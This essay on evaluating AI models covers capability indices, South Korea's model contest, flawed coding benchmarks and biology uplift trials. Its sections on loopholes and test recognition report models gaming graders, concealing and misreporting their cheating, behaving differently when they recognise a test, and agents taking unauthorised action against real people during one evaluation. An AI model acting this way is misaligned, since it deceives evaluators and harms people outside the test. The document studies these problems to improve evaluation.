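It is not obvious what an index that merges benchmarks measures. Kearns tested two common approaches to this problem on results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models. Social scientists use latent factor models, in which a few hidden abilities plus random error produce the scores. This approach ignores the size of the AI models, so size shows up as one dominant "ability". Computer scientists use observational scaling laws, which compress the scores into a few components and use these to predict performance on other tasks. This approach leaves out measurement error, so quirks of particular benchmarks count as capability.

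In Kearns's structured capabilities model, size influences abilities, and abilities plus error produce the scores. When comparing a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one, it first accounts for the advantage expected from size and then uses abilities to explain the remaining difference. It fitted the data better than the latent factor models, after adjusting for the number of parameters in each statistical model, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted data more accurately than the scaling laws did.

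This result counts against treating the ECI as a measure of one underlying ability. It doesn't undermine the ECI as a ranking, since a buyer may not care whether a model's size explains its better performance. The method behind the result would be hard to apply to the leading commercial models because their developers mostly don't publish parameter counts. It would also need a term for reinforcement learning, which raised the index values of OpenAI's models between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss.

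Another way to avoid a single factor is to estimate several abilities from the start. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four, partly because some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both.

Claims about the speed of progress depend on the distances between models' scores as well as their order. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that benchmark data can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. On any one benchmark, each additional ECI point multiplies the odds of success by a constant. But nothing guarantees that a ten-point gain near 130 adds as much to what people can do with the models as a ten-point gain near 170. Stretching the top of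 the scale would keep every model in the same order and make recent progress look even faster.

### South Korea's foundation-model contest

In South Korea, the choice of index helped decide which companies stayed in a national programme. The Ministry of Science and ICT is supporting domestic companies that build their own foundation models, and it drops some at each stage. In the second stage, in 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judgement for 35 and user ratings for 25. The ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, which came fourth. Motif objected and demanded the detailed scores, which the ministry released on 27 August.

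*모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (Lee Seung-hyun, 이승현, 2026), a newspaper column on whether Motif's objection to the evaluation was justified, reports scores of 70.6 points for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG AI Research and 65.8 for Motif. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 depended on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which a private company in San Francisco runs, and 15 on tests by a Korean public agency. Motif came first on the index and last on the Korean tests, the expert judgement and the user ratings.

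Motif complained about how the ministry converted index scores into points. Its model scored 47 on the index and LG's scored 31, but the difference was worth only about four points in the final total. Motif said that this made the benchmarks less able to distinguish the companies. Lee Seung-hyun defends the compression as a sensible correction, because nobody knows what a gap of 16 on the index means. But simply multiplying the gap by 0.25 also gives four points. The ministry could instead have given the top company all 25 points and the others a proportional share. The last column below shows estimated totals under that rule, assuming that the ministry converted the other companies' scores by simple multiplication.

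| Company | Index score | Official total | Estimated total if the top score earned all 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 | 80.5 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 | 80.3 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Motif | 47 | 65.8 | 78.9 |

Under the other scoring rule, LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif. Both rules give the index a maximum of 25 points, and neither is obviously wrong, so the ministry needed to choose and publish one before it saw the scores. Lee Seung-hyun criticizes the ministry for explaining afterward that it had adjusted the criteria flexibly. He also thinks the sample behind the 35-point expert score, written assessments by ten people, is too small.

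He still thinks 25 points is about the right weight for a foreign private index. He argues that a larger share would lead every team to spend public money on climbing one American leaderboard, which tests only English text. Motif had bought a dataset related to the index. The company said it had done no special training to raise its score, and nobody has established any cheating.

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis raised the share of private test material in its index from 20% to 40%. GPT-6 Astra, which had ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the day before, moved up to second place, although the model had not changed. George Cameron, the company's co-founder, told Jang Yu-mi that the revision had nothing to do with Motif and that the same method applies to every model (장유미, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*).

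In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (Seo Hyo-bin, 서효빈, 2026), experts interviewed about the third evaluation stage wanted the ministry to use several benchmarks and state its usability targets in advance. One of them, company executive Park Seung-hee, also asked the ministry to record which model version and surrounding software users had tried, because a user's rating may depend on the interface as much as on the model.

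## Checking whether test scores hold in real use

In South Korea's contest, Motif's model came first on the benchmark index and last in the users' ratings. A model can score well on a test and then do poorly in real use because its training data included the answers, the grading was lax, or the job requires more than the test does. It can also score badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. An evaluator who finds a fault in a test therefore has to work out whether the fault raised or lowered the score.

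### Faulty grading and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. Each is based on a real report of a bug or missing feature that a developer has since resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and its own fix has to pass hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 candidates, and it became a standard measure of programming ability.

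Over six months the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which raised the question of whether the models or the problems were at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In most of these, the tests required details missing from the problem's description. One test called a function by a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for repairs the description didn't cover, such as three repairs when it described only one.

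These faults make scores too low. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to examine problems that o3 struggled with.

Contamination had the opposite effect, raising scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, and Gemini could sometimes do so when given only a problem's ID. The audit doesn't estimate how many points contamination added, so nobody can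 correct the old scores for it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro.

It later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have such weak tests that an incomplete fix can pass. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score. The 30% may be an underestimate, since engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged.

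### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even with sound tests and no contamination, a fix can pass and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into its code. For example, it might duplicate existing code or ignore the project's conventions. In March, METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. At that rate, a model that scores 60% would produce an acceptable fix for only about 30% of the problems. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

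FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, makes the maintainer's judgement part of the score. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented the first version in June in *Introducing FrontierCode*. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric that maintainers write, covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed on 27 October. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some of their criteria are blocking, so a change that fails any of them scores zero.

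The instructions leave some requirements unstated on purpose. A prompt may report a bug in one place when the same bug exists in neighbouring code, and a thorough agent would fix both. This resembles the fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests required work that the description left out. Leaving a requirement unstated is fair only if a competent developer could infer it from the request and the existing code. Developers can disagree about whether a requirement can be inferred, so the score depends heavily on the maintainers' judgement.

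| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28. Stricter criteria may explain only part of that increase, because the tasks also got bigger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code. A score of 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes, because a model that earned 91% of the credit on half the tasks and failed a blocking criterion on the other half would get the same score. Cognition, which publishes these results, also sells its own coding agent.

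### Right once or right every time

Someone who automates a task usually needs the model to succeed every time, but most benchmarks report how often it succeeds on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, and the four questions in each differ only in details such as names or layout. The strictest measure is the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times. The researchers estimated this from six tries at each question.

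The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. The last column below shows what the strict score would be if every try had the same independent chance of error.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
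| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did better than the figures in the last column because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got roughly a dozen questions wrong on almost every try and was nearly always right on the rest. Asking it each question five times and taking the most common answer would therefore improve its score very little. That method works better for a model that occasionally gets many different questions wrong. Across the 18 models, repeated failures and occasional ones each accounted for about half of the shortfall.

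Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

These figures don't give the error rate for everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. They also don't show that people are more consistent than models, because the researchers didn't ask people the same question repeatedly. People working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions (one per family), which is lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score.

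Agents can be inconsistent in more ways, since they take many steps and use tools. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure the consistency of outcomes by running each task several times, finding the success rate p for each task, and averaging this quantity over the tasks:

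consistency = (2p − 1)²

Suppose one agent always completes the same seven of ten tasks and always fails the other three. Its consistency is 1. A second agent has a 70% chance of completing each task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but the first agent's owner can give the three hard tasks to a person, while the second agent's owner has to check every result. An agent that always failed would also have a consistency of 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

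Robustness is how well performance holds up when someone rewords the instructions or a tool fails. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Tests of 15 models on two benchmarks showed that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. In a comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University added that agents often handled technical faults well but could fail when an instruction was reworded. They also warned that grading errors distort measures of predictability, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, predictability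 improved for almost every agent, which suggests that some of the agents' apparent inability to judge their own answers came from errors in the benchmark.

### Points gained through loopholes

A model can also get credit for a task without doing what the evaluator intended. NIST calls this evaluation cheating and distinguishes two kinds. In solution contamination, a model finds information during the test that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without completing the intended task. NIST's AI centre searched its old transcripts for both and found that cheating produced a successful result in at least 0.3% of those for Cybench, a set of security challenges, and at least 4.8% of those for an internal test on software vulnerabilities.

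NIST's definition applies whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. NIST explains that an unintended solution undermines the measurement even if no rule forbade it, and that it disadvantages models that keep to the spirit of the task.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or rules, and it counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This rate is not comparable with NIST's, which includes only successful cheating. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated its published results.

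For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the three ways of treating detected cheating gave METR (2026) very different time horizons:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can make the estimate too low if the model could have completed the task honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

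Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to detect cheating. AISI found that models didn't reliably report it, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the action either. AISI instead uses a second model as a monitor to search the records for suspicious actions, and people review the transcripts. It tested the monitor on cases that people had already identified, but still treats the cheating rates it finds as minimums.

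The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. AISI found no clear trend, but NIST cites research from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more on tasks that had no legitimate solution. Such tasks are a useful check on a test's design, because a model can pass them only by exploiting a loophole.

### When a model recognises the test

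Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, according to its system card, the technical report a developer publishes about a model. OpenAI tracks a broader behaviour called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI measures metagaming only where it appears in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem.

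Counting the transcripts in which a model writes that it suspects a test gives only a minimum for how often it suspects one. If one model does so in 20 transcripts out of 100 and its successor in five, the successor may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise just as many and mention them less often. In its research on metagaming, OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought during training. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. In its safety overview for the same model, it also calls for auditing methods that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

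GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported this behaviour. METR was therefore somewhat reassured that OpenAI would notice more serious problems. It said that it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer problems, since the model might have learned to hide them. That worry is reasonable when cleaner transcripts are the only evidence of improvement. But if both more and fewer visible problems can count as bad news, transcripts alone can't show whether a model has improved, and evaluators need other evidence.

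Evaluators can compare a model's behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in a realistic setting. If the model behaves worse in the realistic setting, its good behaviour in the test was misleading. If it behaves the same in both, the evidence is weaker, because the model may have recognised both as tests.

### Evidence that a score is too low

A score that is too low could make a dangerous model look harmless, which is the biosecurity official's main worry. A small testing budget can cause this error. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's advice to interpret estimates of a model's cyber risk in light of the computing budget used to produce them. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

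Refusals can hide ability too. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its attempts at questions in Humanity's First Exam, which lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. That method suits a buyer, who needs an answer, but someone assessing dangerous capabilities should count refusals separately.

| What the evaluator sees | Likely error in the score | Check |
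|---|---|---|
| Strong models all fail the same items | Too low | Have specialists review the items and their grading |
| The score rises with every increase in budget | Too low | Test with a larger budget |
| The model refuses or runs out of space before answering | Too low as a measure of ability | Report these cases separately |
| Answers contain details that the question doesn't supply | Too high | Use new, unpublished questions of the same type |
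| Successful attempts take an unintended route | Too high | Close the loophole and run the task again |
| Specialists reject answers that passed | Too high as a guide to usefulness | Add the specialists' criteria to the grading |
| The model behaves well only in obvious tests | Too favourable about its behaviour | Compare with realistic tasks and real use |

Several of these errors can affect the same benchmark, as with SWE-bench Verified, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

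### Private questions, transcripts and field tests

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that it keeps private so that developers can't train on the questions. Data providers volunteer an original dataset and a task, and learn how well leading models perform on it. Model providers volunteer their models, and learn how they compare with others on the same data (NIST, 2026). NIST acts as a neutral host and plans to publish scores with their uncertainty.

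The programme opened with three tests and results from a single model, although NIST eventually wants hundreds. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, these tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they provide little evidence about programming agents or severe risks.

Keeping test questions private also makes some faults harder to find, because outside engineers can't check them for overly strict grading, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing 112 of their questions and keeping 432 private. The public questions rank models in almost the same order as the full set does, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But most of the exam's authors work at Google DeepMind, whose models are among those tested, a conflict of interest that a neutral host would avoid. Testing can also expose private questions,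 since an evaluator who runs them through a developer's online service sends them to that developer.

The international network's procedure already includes transcript review, which can also show which rules an agent breaks. Princeton University researchers used it to find that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations in their customer-service tests. They asked NIST to treat releasing transcripts as a condition for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. But AISI warns that pressure to test new models quickly may leave evaluators too little time for review. More capable models may also find ways to cheat that reviewers don't recognise.

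Field tests use real work instead of artificial tasks. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes testing frontier models in the government's own cyber defence, because artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use. Real work includes untidy records and interruptions that a benchmark's author might leave out. It is also harder to repeat under the same conditions, which makes models difficult to compare.

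Realistic tests can harm people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers, and an investigation found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An evaluator can prevent this by cutting the agents off from the internet, but that makes the test less like real use.

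Monitoring a model after release provides evidence from the tasks people actually give it. The laboratory manager could record how often technicians follow its advice and whether their next experiment works. METR says OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use revealed incidents that bore on the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that outsiders need deep access to the company's systems to check whether a model has merely learned to evade such monitoring. Post-release monitoring comes too late to inform the release decision, and it can't rule out a dangerous ability that no user has yet tried to use.

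## Measuring how much AI help changes what people can do

The biology model's 80% score measures how it responds to well-written questions, but the biosecurity official needs to know how far a beginner would get with its answers. The beginner has to notice a problem and describe it, perhaps without knowing the technical terms. They may not realise when the model's answer is wrong, and they still have to carry out a correct answer by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the questions in many biology benchmarks, yet people read the scores as predictions of how useful a model is to novices.

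The score also doesn't measure how well the beginner would have done without the model. Suppose 30 out of 100 beginners finish a laboratory task with its help. The model added very little if 28 of them would have finished with a search engine and some videos, but a great deal if only five would have.

### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't. The evaluator assigns participants to the two groups at random. If participants chose their own group, the more confident ones might all pick the AI group, and the evaluator couldn't separate the model's effect from that of their confidence.

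The comparison group gets the resources people ordinarily have. Hong and colleagues let theirs use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube but blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. A comparison group without internet access would have made almost any model look powerful.

The evaluator defines success and names the main outcome before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to measure 20 outcomes and report the best one, which may have come out well by chance.

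The people who score the work shouldn't know which group it came from. In the Hong trial, two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from different groups together before anyone assessed them. But participants will always know whether they have a chatbot, and this might affect how hard they try.

Uplift is usually expressed as a difference or a ratio. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it, the difference is 15 percentage points and the risk ratio is 2.5.

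Evaluators use "uplift" in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND, a US research institute, has used the term for any improvement in performance from access to AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it for help with harmful real-world tasks. Anthropic uses it much as the British institute does, but doesn't define the method. A study showing that AI helps students write better essays would count as evidence of uplift only under RAND's definition.

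### RAND's suggestions and NIST's draft

RAND researchers were among the first to ask for standards in this area. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) observed that the EU's AI Act required evaluations of general-purpose models, although no standards existed to promote the quality of those evaluations. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gathers practices from statistics, psychology, economics, biology and other fields. It covers the design, implementation, execution and documentation of both uplift studies and benchmarks. The practices aim for internal validity (the study supports its conclusion about its own participants), external validity and reproducibility.

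NIST published its draft, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026, and comments close on 22 February 2027. Unlike RAND, NIST covers benchmarks in a separate document, AI 800-2. RAND addressed its suggestions to developers with duties under the AI Act, and to outside evaluators, policymakers and academics. Neither document is binding, but NIST's final text will probably have more influence because US agencies and contracts can refer to it.

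Hong and colleagues finished their trial 15 months before NIST's draft appeared, so the trial can't show whether NIST's practices produce more dependable results. But commenters could check the draft against some of the problems the trial revealed, such as choosing a sample size when nobody knows how often unaided beginners succeed.

Other evaluators have met similar problems. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and records some of their solutions, including standardised task libraries and versioned evaluation infrastructure. Shared tasks would especially help teams choose a sample size, because a team could see from an earlier team's comparison group what success rate to expect.

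### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, 81% of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. They assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, which together modelled the stages of producing a virus but used harmless materials. The AI group could use the internet and any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off.

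The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. In the table, P is the probability of a result at least as favourable to AI as the one observed if AI made no difference.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), P = 0.759 |
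| Succeeded at cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25, P = 0.059 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28, P = 0.025 |

The AI group therefore did slightly worse on the main outcome, though a difference of one person is too small to be meaningful. It had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant when the analysis included all participants.

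Cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, showed the strongest sign of a benefit. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success was statistically significant among regular attenders, but that comparison is less secure because people decided whether to keep attending after they had been randomly assigned to a group. The groups lost almost equal numbers (13 and 12), which makes serious distortion less likely. Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on four tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which is a bigger concern. A common correction would require P to be below 0.0125, and even the result among regular attenders would not meet that threshold.

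Two further analyses also favoured AI. After seeing how few people had finished, the team pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. AI may have helped people get further through the tasks without helping more of them finish within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion but were associated with a modest benefit.

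The participants' opinions fit that conclusion. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. As the weeks passed, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies that make the models, paid for part of the trial. The Forum and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

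### "No effect found" and "no effect"

The interval for the ratio of success rates on the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so AI could have cut the rate to about 2% or raised it to about 17%. The trial therefore can't support a developer's claim that its models don't help novices or a critic's claim that they do.

The trial was too small for the success rates it met. Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task without AI, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates:

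people per group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The numerator is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1875), or about 2.18. Dividing it by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives 97 people per group. The Hong trial had groups of 76 and 77. With groups of 77, the chance of detecting the rise falls to about 70%.

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and so needs fewer people, about 77 per group in this example. That would have been just enough. But the number grows quickly as success becomes rarer, even if AI doubles the success rate each time (two-sided test, 80% power):

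| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 79 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

Studies of severe harm have serious difficulty detecting the effect of AI help, because almost everyone fails at the tasks that matter most. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

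Counting completed steps partly solves the problem, since far more people finish a single step than the whole sequence. The evaluator then has to argue that progress through the steps makes eventual success more likely. That seems plausible if the later steps mostly take patience, but less so if one of them stops nearly everybody.

Asking how large an effect the results can exclude is more useful than asking whether there was an effect. An official could decide before the trial that a doubling of success would be worrying. The main result of the Hong trial doesn't exclude a doubling, but it does exclude a fivefold increase for the models and participants in the trial.

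### Smaller trials and paper exercises

Most other trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks had fewer participants, according to a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's 2024 trial had 100 participants, half experts and half students, and found at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant. Anthropic's 2025 laboratory study had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. Another laboratory trial that year had five people in each group, and the AI group tended to do better. With groups that small, a result of four successes against one wouldn't be significant.

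The largest ratio in the comparison comes from a study in which 57 novices worked on computer-based tasks instead of at a laboratory bench. Their accuracy was 4.16 times as high with AI. This result may be consistent with the Hong trial, because participants can hand in what the model wrote on a written task but still have to carry out a laboratory task themselves. Evaluators who measure uplift on written plans should therefore not present it as uplift in carrying them out.

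*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should give up on statistical power altogether. Based on a trial of its protocol with volunteers, it concludes that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. A bare success rate does leave out most of what happens in a laboratory over two months. But a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release does face a yes-or-no decision, and a detailed description of ten people can't show how often the model makes the difference between failure and success. A large trial that keeps good records can provide both that frequency and a detailed account of behaviour.

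### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

People disagreed about what the Hong trial showed. Some thought it confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that comes only from practice and that a chatbot can't supply. If so, the result would be reassuring for years. Others thought the mid-2025 models just weren't good enough, in which case it would be reassuring only until the next release.

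*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations, concentrating on the task that involved a lot of planning on the computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for this task, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that hands-on skill was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the reanalysis, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, compared with 21% among the 56 originally recorded as choosing correctly.

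The 41% may be too high for beginners in general, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, bad advice clearly caused some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. They suggest that a new trial could find more uplift, which is a reasonable prediction, but only a trial with people can test it.

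### When nobody wants to be in the comparison group

Comparison groups are becoming harder to recruit as more people rely on AI. METR found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower, and began a larger experiment in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that they no longer trusted the new experiment's data, partly because more and more programmers declined to take part to avoid working without AI. If those who benefit most from AI stay away, the estimated benefit is too low. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also changed who volunteered, and some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made their working time hard to measure.

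One solution is to give all participants AI but assign them different models. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures how much a new model improves on an old one, but the biosecurity official wants to know how much either adds to a person working without AI, which also requires an earlier trial of the older model.

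### What a trial costs, and what it may leave out

Even a trial that goes well produces results about old models. The Hong paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. The newest major model in the trial was GPT-5, which participants had for only the final two weeks. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and this autumn's best model scores 174. Evaluators can't repeat an eight-week trial for every release, but they can check new models against the old transcripts, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. This takes much less work and can show when a result no longer holds.

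The participants also differ from real attackers in ways that bias the result in both directions. An attacker might work for years, have skilled colleagues, or be far more determined than a student on an hourly wage. But the trial supplied an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and it divided the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and link the stages together. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

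Some trial results may never be published. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing the Hong trial before authorising it. If a trial found a large uplift, a board might reasonably block publication, since an attacker could learn from the paper which models are worth using. The published trials would then show less uplift than the full set of trials, and outsiders could not correct for the difference. Giving a government institute confidential access to the unpublished results would help the institute but not the public.

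### What DualChem can stand in for

Because trials are slow, evaluators also use questions written by experts. DualChem, which Scale AI released in October 2026, is the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, curated by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%.

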